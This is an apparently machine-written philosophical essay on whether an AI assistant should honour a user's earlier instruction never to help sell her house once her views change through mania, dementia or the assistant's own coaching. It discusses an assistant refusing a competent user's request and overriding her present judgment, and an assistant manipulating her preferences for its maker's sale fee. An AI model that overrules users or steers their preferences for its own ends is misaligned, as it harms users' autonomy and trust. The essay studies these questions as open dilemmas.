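# How AI systems should honor commitments people make before a transformative change

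## The question and the ideas it rests on

People often try to settle in advance what will happen to them. Someone signs a form refusing a ventilator, hands a friend the car keys before a party, or puts savings into an account that stays locked until retirement. Each of these is a commitment, an instruction that a person wants others to follow later, possibly against the person's own wishes at that time. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about commitments for decades, mostly in cases where illness takes away a person's ability to decide.

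An AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations, pays bills and writes letters can also decline to do these things, and its user can ask it in advance to decline. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, gives a sample charter in which a chief financial officer forbids an AI agent to treat the officer's latest instruction as automatically superior to thresholds set earlier. But the same assistant may talk with its user every day, and the talk can alter what the user wants. A ventilator form never did that. If a person changes deeply after making a commitment, and the assistant that is supposed to enforce it helped to change them, should it follow the earlier self or the later self? (Both phrases mean the same person, before and after the change. They leave open whether a deep enough change makes someone new.)

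### Nadia's house

In a hypothetical case, Nadia has an AI assistant that manages her correspondence and money. She tells it never to help her sell the family house, even if she asks. Some years later, she asks it to help her sell the house. The case has three versions, which differ only in what happens between the two instructions.

- (a) Nadia has bipolar disorder and is in a manic episode. She has hardly slept for a week and wants the money for a business she thought of on Tuesday. The episode will pass.
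- (b) Nadia has dementia. She says cheerfully that the house should go, but she cannot keep in mind what a sale would involve, and she will not recover.
- (c) Nadia is well. For a year the same assistant has coached her daily, at first about sleep and work, then about what she wants from the rest of her life. She reasons as well as before, remembers her old instruction and can say what a sale would cost her. She no longer cares about the house.

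### Mania and the Ulysses contract

The manic version is the usual example of a Ulysses contract, an agreement that others will enforce a person's earlier choice and ignore a later attempt to cancel it. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) that the Sirens' song destroys sailors who come near. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs them to untie him, they must add more ropes.

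In psychiatry, the same arrangement is called a self-binding directive. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, define it as a psychiatric directive with a clause in which a person consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under specified conditions. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* adds that the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

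Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a man whose history shows why someone might want this. P, a 48-year-old former electrician, has had about twenty hospital admissions, and during one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. He hates compulsory treatment, but when he is well he asks his doctors to impose it as soon as he starts talking fast, "bible-bashing" or going travelling, because in his experience they wait until the damage is done. Nadia is in much the same position when she is manic. She has been through episodes before, she regards them as illness for most of the year, and in a month or so she will be well again and living with whatever she did.

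In the meantime, she lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that almost all theorists include: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. Because capacity belongs to single decisions, Nadia may be unable to decide about the house but able to choose her dinner. (The entry deals with medical decisions; similar questions come up about money, under somewhat different legal rules.) Someone who sounds sharp can also lack capacity. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. In mania, the loss goes with poor insight and appreciation, whereas patients on general medical wards more often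 lose cognitive abilities. While manic, Nadia might correctly quote the last six sale prices on her street and still lack the capacity to decide about the house.

Writers disagree about whether a Ulysses contract should bind only someone who has lost capacity. Gergel and Owen insist that it should. In their model, the warning signs trigger an assessment, and anyone who still has capacity can revoke the contract. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the usual contract as one that others will enforce when the patient is most likely legally competent. The difference hardly matters for manic Nadia, but it determines whether a Ulysses contract could apply at all to the Nadia whom the assistant coached.

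### Dementia and the advance directive

An advance directive is a set of instructions about future treatment that takes effect if the person loses the capacity to decide. The dementia version has this structure, though Nadia's instruction concerns a house, so in practice she would probably want a power of attorney as well. *Why have I not been told about this?*, a survey of people with bipolar disorder, notes that, unlike with mania, someone who writes a directive for dementia has no experience of the decisions they are making in advance and is unlikely to regain capacity. P can look back on his last episode, but Nadia has no earlier dementia to learn from and won't recover to say whether she approves of how her instruction was handled.

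When a patient lacks the capacity to make a medical decision, a surrogate has to make it for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes how the surrogate should decide under the prevailing view in law and medical ethics. If the patient left a directive about the matter, the surrogate should follow it. If she did not, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, based on her past decisions and values. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate should decide by her best interests, meaning what would be good for her. Lawyers have traditionally understood best interests in generic terms such as comfort and freedom from pain, although according to the entry there is no reason they could not be as individual as the patient.

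These standards can give different answers about the house. Nadia's instruction forbids the sale. Substituted judgment might permit it if she would rather have sold the house than put her children into debt for her care, and did not think of that when she said "never". Best interests might favor the sale if the money pays for a place with a garden where she is happy.

The entry's own example of conflict is harder. A woman who identified with her intellect refuses, in advance, to have her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer has that concern and enjoys music and gardening. The dispute over whether her earlier choice still binds is about precedent autonomy, the claim that a competent choice has to respect after the person loses capacity. Whether she has revoked the choice is a separate, smaller question. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which covers directives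 to withhold food and drink in late dementia, argues that a patient who shows a desire to drink has not revoked the directive, because revoking it requires understanding it. By the same reasoning, Nadia's cheerful request does not cancel her old instruction. Her request is still evidence of what she wants now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity holds that caretakers must at least consider the present wishes of people who cannot decide.

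### Coaching, which fits neither

Coached Nadia has all four abilities, so an advance directive would never take effect for her. Under Gergel and Owen's rule, she could also revoke a Ulysses contract whenever she chose.

She has been through a transformative change, which is a change in what a person values or can do that is so deep that they could not fully foresee how they would see things afterwards. The term adapts an idea of the philosopher L. A. Paul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul's transformative experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also reshape their core preferences and life goals. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Critics reply that people can know more beforehand than this suggests, since they can learn a fair amount about parenthood by raising a much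 younger sibling or through a good enough imagination. The definition used here avoids most of that criticism because it only requires that people could not foresee their later view fully.

A transformative change can happen gradually. In the entry's account of love, two people have coffee, then dinner, and no single step transforms either of them, yet decades later they have a bond they could not have imagined at the start. A year of daily coaching can change someone in the same way. There may be no day on which the assistant could have told Nadia that she was about to change and asked whether the instruction about the house still stood.

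Nadia's is also an induced preference change, a change in what a person wants that an AI system's actions helped to cause. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve when it can influence them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences are normally changeable and open to influence. They draw on earlier research in psychology and economics, and report no new measurements, to argue that people's short-term wants, practical goals, identities and values all shift over a lifetime and are formed partly through the tools people use. Their argument makes it plausible that a coach could loosen Nadia's attachment to a house, but doesn't establish how often that would happen.

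"Induced" implies no blame. The assistant induced the change whether it wore Nadia down or asked good questions and listened to the answers.

The medical instruments normally assume that the enforcer plays no part in causing the change. P's psychiatrists do not cause his mania, and a daughter with a power of attorney does not cause her mother's dementia. Nadia's assistant is more like one of the influences changing her. Scholten and colleagues report worries about undue influence, but from relatives and professionals while a patient is drafting a directive. In Nadia's case, the influence affects her decision to cancel. If the assistant defers to her whenever she has capacity, it can escape any commitment by changing the person who made it, even unintentionally.

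Nadia explicitly authorized the assistant to hold her to her commitment, so at least nobody has to guess whether she wanted that. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes explicit authorization from an assistant's own reading of who its user is.

### Four questions

Arguments about cases like these tend to shift between four questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

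| | Manic episode | Dementia | Year of coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she decide about the house now? | Probably not, but soon again | No, and not later | Yes |
| Was the earlier choice well made? | She knew the danger from experience | She had never lived with dementia | She did not foresee the coaching |
| Did the change come about fairly? | Illness, nobody's doing | Illness, nobody's doing | Depends on what the assistant did |
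| Can she undo the sale? | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |

A capacity assessment concerns Nadia's present state of mind. It can establish that she understands and appreciates the sale, but not how she came to want it. The case rules out the possibility that she isn't thinking straight, so if something is wrong in the coaching version, as some people may feel, the problem must lie elsewhere.

Nadia could have had capacity on the evening she spoke and still not have chosen well. It also matters whether someone pressed her, whether she had thought about needing money for care, and whether she spoke in the week after her mother's funeral. Scholten and colleagues report that patients and professionals also worry about instructions that go out of date and wording that people later interpret differently. Schrage would base a charter's authority on whether its author wrote it after reflection, in explicit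 terms, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by results. Even if Nadia met all these conditions, she might have had no idea that a year of coaching was coming, and her choice might not cover it.

Whether a change in someone's preferences was fair depends on the process that produced it. Suppose one assistant helped Nadia talk through her grief, and another steered her away from the house because the assistant's maker earns a fee on sales. Both could leave her with the same preferences and the same capacity. Deliberately shaping preferences is not always unfair. Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and public health campaigns aim to change what people want, and many people approve. Even if the process was unfair, that would not settle what to do next, because the later self still has to run her life with the preferences she now has.

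Some acts are easier to reverse than others, and this can matter more than anything else in the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on transformative experience, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advises people facing a transformative decision to make the change less abrupt and delay the point of no return, for instance by living together before they marry. Nadia could get a valuation or rent out the house for a year. Neither step requires anyone to decide which self is right. But delay also has drawbacks, because a buyer may withdraw, and a woman with dementia may not have many years to enjoy the garden.

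### Wronging her either way

Either response can wrong the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity makes this point about medical decisions. Finding capacity where it is missing leaves a person unprotected, and denying it where it is present takes away her power to direct her own life. The entry calls both moral failures. The coaching case is more complicated because the assistant could fail Nadia with either response even though her capacity is not in doubt.

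If the assistant holds Nadia to an instruction she gave before her views changed, it overrules her current judgment even though she reasons well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI which anchors users to their present values may prevent the experiences through which people grow. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the population's overall utility. This result is weak evidence about one person who asked to be held to her word, but the worry still applies. How serious the wrong is depends on what the assistant controls. Its refusal is an inconvenience if Nadia can ring an estate agent herself, but it is closer to physical restraint if every document and payment goes through the assistant.

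If the assistant defers to Nadia now, it lets down the earlier Nadia, who trusted it to handle this situation. Schrage argues that an agent that follows the latest instruction also takes a side, because it favors the person's current self. In one example, a finance chief sets a rule about contract renewals, then tells the agent at 11 p.m. to push one through anyway. Schrage's agent logs the conflict for the finance chief to review, without complying or refusing. For major decisions, the charter has the agent ask which assumption, criterion of success, constraint or trade-off has changed. That would help with a tired executive. But coached Nadia could truthfully answer that her idea of success has changed, and the assistant still wouldn't know whether it had changed her fairly.

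The two wrongs also differ in who is left to object. If the assistant helps Nadia sell the house during a manic episode, she will find out within weeks and object. If it helps her sell after the year of coaching, she will probably be pleased, partly because of the assistant's own influence. If it refuses at that point, she will object at once and argue well. An assistant that relied only on complaints would therefore hear only from the later self.

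## Arguments about advance directives after a person loses capacity

Doctors who look first to a patient's directive, then to substituted judgment and only then to her best interests are extending a rule about competent patients. A competent adult may refuse treatment that would help her, and her doctors have to accept her refusal. On the usual reasoning, if doctors must respect her choices while she can make them, they must still respect those choices after she loses capacity. *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity*, a chapter by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, mentions that directives can also protect a patient from invasive and futile treatment, or let her act altruistically, for example by sparing her family the cost of her care.

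According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives, this approach best suits patients who have lost consciousness, the group for whom lawyers first developed it. A patient in a persistent vegetative state has no new interests that could conflict with her old ones, but someone with dementia can lose capacity and still enjoy her days.

*Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the best-known example, that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to suppose that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Vogelstein's *Autonomy and the Moral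 Authority of Advance Directives* describes a similar patient, Jane, who will die of a bacterial infection unless she is given antibiotics, which would easily cure it. Jane often told her family she would rather be dead than live like this, but now she looks forward to her television shows.

Nobody will die over Nadia's house, but the version in which she has dementia has the same structure.

### Dworkin's defense of the earlier choice

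Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, first asks why anyone should respect a healthy person's choice when it is bad for that person. He rejects the popular answer that people generally know their own interests best, which he calls the evidentiary view, because autonomy also protects people who knowingly act against their interests. Many smokers agree that they should stop, and a patient may turn down a treatment he needs so that someone else can have it, but others must still respect both choices.

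Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, on which autonomy makes people responsible for shaping their lives according to their own character and convictions, even if some of them waste the opportunity. Their choices deserve respect because they have a general capacity to run a life in this way. A person can keep that capacity after losing the ability to follow one complicated decision. Nadia could fail an assessment about selling a house and still be able to run her life. Dworkin thinks people with serious dementia lose the general capacity, and with it the right of autonomy over what happens to them now. They keep a right to have others look after their interests.

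On the evidentiary view, a directive someone wrote before losing capacity would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in conditions they have never experienced. On the integrity view, the directive is binding, because controlling your whole life includes deciding what happens to you once you are incompetent.

Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man then pleads for blood while competent, Dworkin would give it to him. But suppose the man pleads for blood after an accident has deranged him, and he will recover and be appalled to have received it. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The cases differ because the deranged man has lost the capacity to change his mind. His expected regret does not explain the difference, because Dworkin would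 also give blood to a competent man who was sure to be appalled the next day.

Dworkin later added an argument about welfare in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. An experiential interest ends when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving a woman dolls because she loved them at six. But a sailor who cares about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and after his death it still makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake. In the same way, others can satisfy Margo's old interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia even though she no longer understands it. Dworkin holds that this interest is still hers because she is the same individual, and that the interests she defined while autonomous remain her most important ones.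 In his view, her welfare and her autonomy therefore both favor letting her die. He concedes that many people would be outraged, and that there may be good reasons to treat a patient who pleads for life, but he insists that treating her would violate her autonomy.

The autonomy argument covers property too. One of Dworkin's examples is a living will in which a man leaves his money to charity rather than have it spent on his care. For Nadia, much depends on what she meant by "never". Dworkin requires a past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, not just evidence that the choice would have been in character. If she was thinking about a future whim or a pushy estate agent, she made no decision about dementia. Her reason matters to the welfare argument. A belief that the house should stay in the family would be a critical interest, which survives her dementia, while a love of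 sitting in the kitchen would be an experiential interest, which ends when she stops enjoying it. Dworkin would have the assistant refuse to help with the sale if she had decided about dementia and has now lost the general capacity to direct her life.

### Dresser and the patient's present interests

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, the law professor Dresser objects to following advance directives on the ground that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future. A patient who can no longer value having made a choice gains nothing when others follow it, and she may suffer for it. Dresser points out that people often revise their idea of a life worth living after they become ill. Competent patients can act on the revised idea, but a directive may hold incompetent patients to a view they would have dropped. The same problem can arise when a patient once asked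 for every available treatment but now finds it a torment.

Dresser also suspected that decisions made in the name of a patient's past wishes often served other people. A Massachusetts court allowed dialysis to end for Earle Spring, a 78-year-old nursing home patient with dementia, because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. The court cited no clear evidence of what he had wanted, and he had accepted dialysis while apparently competent. According to media reports, his nurses said he had told them he wanted to live. Dresser proposed that decisions should depend on the patient's present best interests, and that courts should openly debate whether the interests of family and society also count.

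Dworkin's sailor example is a good reply to the claim that satisfying past interests is pointless, but it does not show how much those interests weigh. Vogelstein notes that several leading theories of well-being have no room for critical interests, including hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. Someone who accepts critical interests still has to show that Jane's interest in not living with dementia outweighs her interest in going on with a happy life. If refusing treatment meant a year of agony before she died, few people would say that her old values made this good for her, so present experience must outweigh those values at some point.

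Dresser's practical conclusions are more moderate than her theoretical objection might suggest. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes be set aside when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she supports limits on directives partly because society has duties to protect people with disabilities.

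If Dresser is right about interests, the assistant should ask whether a sale would make the rest of Nadia's life better. A sale might do so if the money pays for somewhere with a garden and more company. If a move would frighten her, that fear, rather than her old instruction, is the reason the assistant should not help sell the house.

### How much ability the later self needs

Dworkin's argument depends on a threshold below which a person's present outlook loses its authority. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of his reasoning but thinks he puts the threshold in the wrong place. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. People in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease often lose the ability to act on convictions before they lose the ability to have them. A woman who once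 prized her independence may no longer care about it, and may be too confused to plan a visit to her daughter, yet still believe that family comes first. Jaworska thinks this conviction is enough to give her present interests authority, and that a surrogate can do the planning.

As Carter summarizes Jaworska's account, people who value something, rather than just want it, think they are right to value it, tie it to their self-worth, and regard it as important whatever experiences it brings. They can do this without having a view of their life as a whole.

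Carter also considers how Dworkin could reply. Dementia might produce values that do not express a person's real character, as a powerful hallucinogenic drug can. Someone on such a drug may announce new values, but nobody would hold him to them the next day. Carter rejects this reply because it depends on what counts as staying true to one's character. If a person must keep to one consistent story, then most healthy adults fail. Carter, for example, once sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later noticed how bad the songs were. If integrity requires only that others can trace how someone's values changed, then Margo meets that standard, because others can trace the effects of dementia too.

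A better objection to Jaworska comes from a case that resembles Nadia's. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives her neighbors heirlooms that she once badly wanted to keep in the family. In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold from valuing to caring, meaning a sustained emotional attachment to something. Ms. Bell evidently still cares about making people happy, so on this view her former wish about the heirlooms does not count. Now suppose that she still cares about some things at eighty-five but about nothing by eighty-eight. Her former wish would not count at eighty-five but would count again at eighty-eight. Franklin-Hall thinks that a former value's importance should depend on how the person now relates to that particular value, and asks whether she can still understand it.

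Nadia's cheerfulness about the sale may or may not reflect something she values. If she wants a young family to have the house because children ought to have a garden, she is expressing a value, and Jaworska would let it override the old instruction. The assistant would then have to help her act on that value, which might mean renting the house to a family instead of selling it. If she just says "oh, sell it" casually, the remark is weak evidence that she values anything about the sale. But on Jaworska's account, the old instruction applies again only if she has lost the capacity to value or care about anything.

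The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires even less of the later self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks much of the point of autonomy is to let people control their experiences through their own choices. In her view, anyone who can still make choices and have preferences has some autonomy that deserves protection. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a related right to present autonomy, based on the sense of liberty it gives people with dementia. A follower of Dworkin can agree that this kind of control matters but still think that choices based on convictions matter far more.

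Shiffrin's reason for protecting choice applies most clearly to choices whose results a person can feel. If Nadia chooses to stay in her bedroom or sit in someone else's garden, she will notice whether she gets her way. But she cannot keep in mind what selling the house involves, and a transfer of title may change nothing in her day. Her wish to sell the house still counts in favor of selling it, but less than a wish to leave the house would count in favor of letting her leave.

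### Whether she is the same person

Dworkin's argument assumes that Margo is still the same person after becoming ill. Dresser questions this using the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that identity over time is a matter of degree and depends on connections between memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. If dementia breaks nearly all of these connections, a directive may amount to one person giving orders about another. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

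Buchanan and Brock offer a way to uphold some directives even if the patient is no longer the same person who wrote them. They ask whether the patient is a person in the philosophical sense, a being with capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness. If she is, nobody else may take over her affairs, including the earlier person who wrote the directive. If she isn't, they think the earlier person has "something like a property right" in her successor, much as people have a say over what happens to their corpses. The encyclopedia entry calls this controversial, and the comparison to a corpse looks strained because the successor can still enjoy music and feel pain.

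Someone could lose personhood and still exist. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that humans may fundamentally be conscious minds, and a mind could lose its higher capacities and remain the same mind.

The identity objection would apply to Nadia's property as well as her instructions. If the woman now living in the house is a new person, then both the old instruction and the house belong to someone else. Yet nobody proposes carrying out a person's will because of a severe enough diagnosis. As long as everyone treats the property, pension and daughter as still Nadia's, it is hard to treat only her instructions as someone else's.

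Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, reaches a similar doubt about directives without claiming that anyone has ceased to exist. He thinks prudential concern, the special concern people have for their own past and future, should weaken as psychological connections weaken. Someone facing severe Alzheimer's disease would then have only slight reason for this kind of concern about the patient she will become, and the patient would have equally slight reason to care about her old plans. DeGrazia replies that the concern can be stronger if the earlier person saw her last years as part of her own life story. But Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that people cannot create prudential concern by choosing a story. Believing that a neighbor's life is part of your own, for example, would not give you a prudential reason to care about the neighbor's future.

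McMahan still sides with the earlier person if the patient is no longer a person. He thinks that the earlier interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life, and that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on. Jaworska disputes the claim about the patient's interest in living. She argues that a bad ending can do only limited damage to a successful life story, whereas the patient's survival is at stake. If the stronger interests should prevail, Nadia's case depends on how much she would gain from the sale. A much better home might outweigh her old attachment, but a few extra interest payments would not. If she is still a person, as someone who chats cheerfully about her house may well be, then on McMahan's account her present interests should decide the matter.

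### Former desires and authentic preferences

Vogelstein argues against precedent autonomy without raising the question of identity. He claims that respecting a person's autonomy means honoring only her current desires, and among these the strongest ones that she holds competently. He counts values and plans as desires.

Vogelstein's main evidence is a thought experiment. On Monday, Jim orders a car in blue, a color that means everything good and holy to him. On Tuesday, a rare illness permanently destroys his color vision and all his concepts and memories of color. That night the dealer phones his wife, Anne, who must confirm the special paint immediately or lose the chance to get it. Jim no longer knows what blue is and does not care whether anyone satisfies his former desires. Vogelstein expects most people to agree that Anne can pick another color without violating Jim's autonomy. If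 so, he argues, Jane's former desire to refuse antibiotics should not bind her doctors either.

The story is partly a reply to the philosopher John Davis, who defends precedent autonomy. Davis suggests that former desires seem not to matter only because a newer desire has usually replaced them. For example, a man who once wanted to attend every Red Sox game now wants to spend some evenings with his family. But Jim has no competing desire, and his former one still seems not to matter.

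Critics can object that Jim never asked for a blue car in the event that he stopped wanting one, whereas Jane did ask for her directive to be followed if her wishes changed. Vogelstein answers that the content of a former desire should not determine whether it counts, and that people who hope others will follow their own directives are biased judges of such cases. The first answer is doubtful because, as Franklin-Hall notes, people want many things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. Someone who wants pizza tonight does not want it delivered after the craving has gone. Jim's wish for a blue car may have been of this kind, in which case it lapsed when he stopped wanting one. Jane's directive and Nadia's "even if she asks" were both meant for a time when they might feel differently.

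Vogelstein thinks only a small proportion of incompetent patients have really lost the desires behind their directives, so his view counts against fewer directives than it first appears to. People keep their desires while they sleep. He argues that Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness keeps his too, because otherwise it would be a mystery how the same conviction returned when he recovered. If Nadia likewise keeps her desires during a manic episode, that would explain why others should hold her to what she said before it. In dementia, the answer depends on whether she has lost her attachment to the house or still has it but cannot access it. If she becomes upset on other afternoons when a stranger measures the windows, she probably still has it. If she has lost it, Vogelstein would decide by her well-being and give her old wish at most a little weight, out of respect for her as a person.

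Carter would replace both autonomy and beneficence with the single principle of finding out what the patient authentically prefers. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Christman, Carter treats a preference as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it. Margo cannot reflect this way, so someone else must do it for her, using her stable behavior as evidence. Carter imagines what today's Margo would think if she could reflect, because the Margo who signed the directive did not know what living with dementia would be like. This imagined Margo would probably disown the directive, since she is contented day after day.

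One objection is that a Margo who could reflect might start to mind having dementia. Carter replies that this is irrelevant because the real Margo will always have dementia. This reply is the weakest step in the argument, because the real Margo will never have the added ability to reflect either, and Carter gives no convincing reason to imagine that ability while ignoring what it might lead her to think.

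The proposal is more useful when a directive gives reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation because she did not want to live with dementia and because the procedure is violent and rarely works on frail patients. Her contentment casts doubt on the first reason but not on her dislike of pain, so Carter would keep the refusal. Nadia's assistant could treat her "never" the same way. If she gave the instruction because she dreaded ending up among strangers, and she still cries when her daughter leaves, her reason still holds even though she no longer mentions the house. If she wanted to keep the house to impress her brother, and no longer cares what he thinks, the instruction no longer has a basis. Carter would also want more evidence than one cheerful remark that her disposition had changed.

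### When the later self has lost nothing

These arguments support the earlier self far less if Nadia has spent a year being coached. Dworkin describes a competent Jehovah's Witness who had asked others to bind him as explicitly as Nadia did. Dworkin would still give him blood when he pleaded for it, because Dworkin counts even a moment of weakness as an exercise of autonomy if the person has the general capacity to live by his convictions. The coached Nadia has that capacity and is not obviously being weak.

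A defender of her old instruction might say that selling the house would spoil the integrity of her life. Dworkin does say that a person with dementia may have lost the relevant capacity if their choices break radically with their earlier values. But if the same test applied to people without dementia, every religious convert would fail it. Franklin-Hall raises the related problem that, if consistency with earlier themes were enough, others could override fully competent people to keep them faithful to the lives they had been leading. Dworkin avoids this problem by letting a person's current convictions define her critical interests for as long as she has such convictions.

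His critics give coached Nadia at least as much authority. Jaworska compares a patient with dementia to an ordinary person whose values have changed, and Dresser objects that incompetent patients cannot act on a change of mind as competent people can. Buchanan and Brock let the earlier self control a successor only if the successor is no longer a person, and McMahan gives the earlier self's interests priority only in that case.

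Parfit supplies the main exception in a story that Dresser retells. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, and tells her that if he later asks for her consent, she should regard him as someone else. Parfit thinks that when he does ask, she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from the promise because the man she made it to no longer exists, even if the later husband has lost no abilities.

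Dresser asks whether a promise to someone who has ceased to exist should bind the wife against the strong interests of the man she now lives with. Parfit's theory can also favor the husband as he is now. Dresser reports that, under this theory, people can fully commit only their present selves, and a commitment weakens as their psychological connections to their earlier selves weaken. Whichever side it favors, the theory fits coached Nadia poorly, because she remembers giving the instruction and can explain why she gave it. A year of conversations has changed what she cares about, but she still has many psychological connections to the woman who gave it.

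Carter's test is the only one of these that could consider how Nadia's wish to sell the house came about. Christman requires that the reflection be free of manipulation. If the assistant wore Nadia down, and she would disown her new indifference to the house once she understood this, her request to sell is not authentic. If it only asked good questions, the test gives no reason to doubt her. Unlike Margo, Nadia can do the reflecting herself, provided someone tells her what the assistant did.

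## Arguments about contracts that bind a person's future self

People who sign a Ulysses contract expect to object later and want those objections ignored, whereas people who sign an advance directive may never object to it. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) distinguishes two parts of a Ulysses contract, enforcing the earlier choice and ignoring the later attempt to cancel it, and Nadia asked her assistant to do both.

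Without the words "even if I ask", Nadia's contract would be useless, since she could cancel it just when she needed it. But the usefulness of those words does not give them authority. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. Then he tells them to forget that order and retreat. They should retreat, because he is still the general, and nothing he put into the first order could change that. In the same way, Nadia's "even if I ask" does not show that the assistant may refuse her. If it may, the reason must be something about her state when she asks.

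In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the sailors in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone can always know.

### Schelling on self-command

Most planning involves no conflict between a person's present and future selves. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling gives the example of a man who knows he will want to watch a movie tonight and makes sure his hotel room has a television. Another man asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and he might even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

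The man who wants the television acts like a manager who looks after all his future moods evenhandedly. The other man has no such manager. People like him act as if two selves took turns, each trying to control what the other does, though Schelling does not insist that there really are two. One self keeps no liquor in the house, or puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room. These tricks often fail because the other self can, for example, go out and buy a bottle, so people ask their friends for help.

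Schelling thinks friends usually know which version of a person to help. If a man asks them to keep him from driving drunk, they feel obliged to the sober man, who will want an explanation in the morning. Schelling's central example seemed just as easy to him at first. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab begs them not to, and until the iron touches him he understands the situation perfectly, probably better than the sailors do. But no viewer thinks they should let him go.

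Schelling then doubted his own reaction. He was sure that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but it was easy for him to be brave when he was not about to be burned. He also wondered whether he would take back his thanks on hearing that the other leg was infected too. He could find no way to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it would add, any more than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's life. He concluded that he had sided with the Ahab who wants to live without comparing anything.

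The people who judge such cases also have their own interests. Schelling notes that he writes only when he is awake, so nobody speaks for the self that would rather stay in bed. He prefers the people around him to be sober and to get their work done, which gives him a reason to side with their sober selves, whether or not those are their real selves.

Schelling's hardest case is a patient who pleads at night to die and at midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. The patient at night may be caught in a gloom that will pass by morning, or the patient at midday may have forgotten how bad the nights are and so keep condemning himself to another. Schelling suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the authentic self, because "both selves can be authentic". If so, the people at the bedside would have to be fair to two selves who need opposite things.

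This doubt applies to manic Nadia, who will be well in a month and may be manic again next year. The selves Schelling describes alternate in this way, so each has a future to protect. The doubt applies less directly to the Nadia whom the assistant coached, because her earlier self will not return to live in the house.

### Franklin-Hall's criterion

Franklin-Hall offers a way to choose between the two selves without deciding which is the real one. On his view, a person can bind herself only insofar as her earlier will expresses the values she still holds at the later time better than her later will does. He judges both instructions by what she values when the contract is enforced, including values she is not acting on at that moment.

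Much then depends on which values are still hers. In his article on dementia, Franklin-Hall decides this by whether she is answerable for dropping a value, a notion he also uses in *Binding the Self*. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why she held the value, so that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She has then revised the value, and it no longer counts. If illness has taken away her ability to understand it, she never revised it, and it is still hers. He gives the example of Don, who once meant to stay a bachelor for life and is now happily married with a child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can see why having no family responsibilities appealed to him, so he has revised that outlook.

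The case for enforcing Nadia's old instruction while she is manic is fairly clear. She had a business idea on Tuesday, has hardly slept, and has not reconsidered how much she values the house or being able to pay her bills next year. She very probably still holds the values behind the instruction, which expresses them better than her request does. The assistant should refuse to help with the sale.

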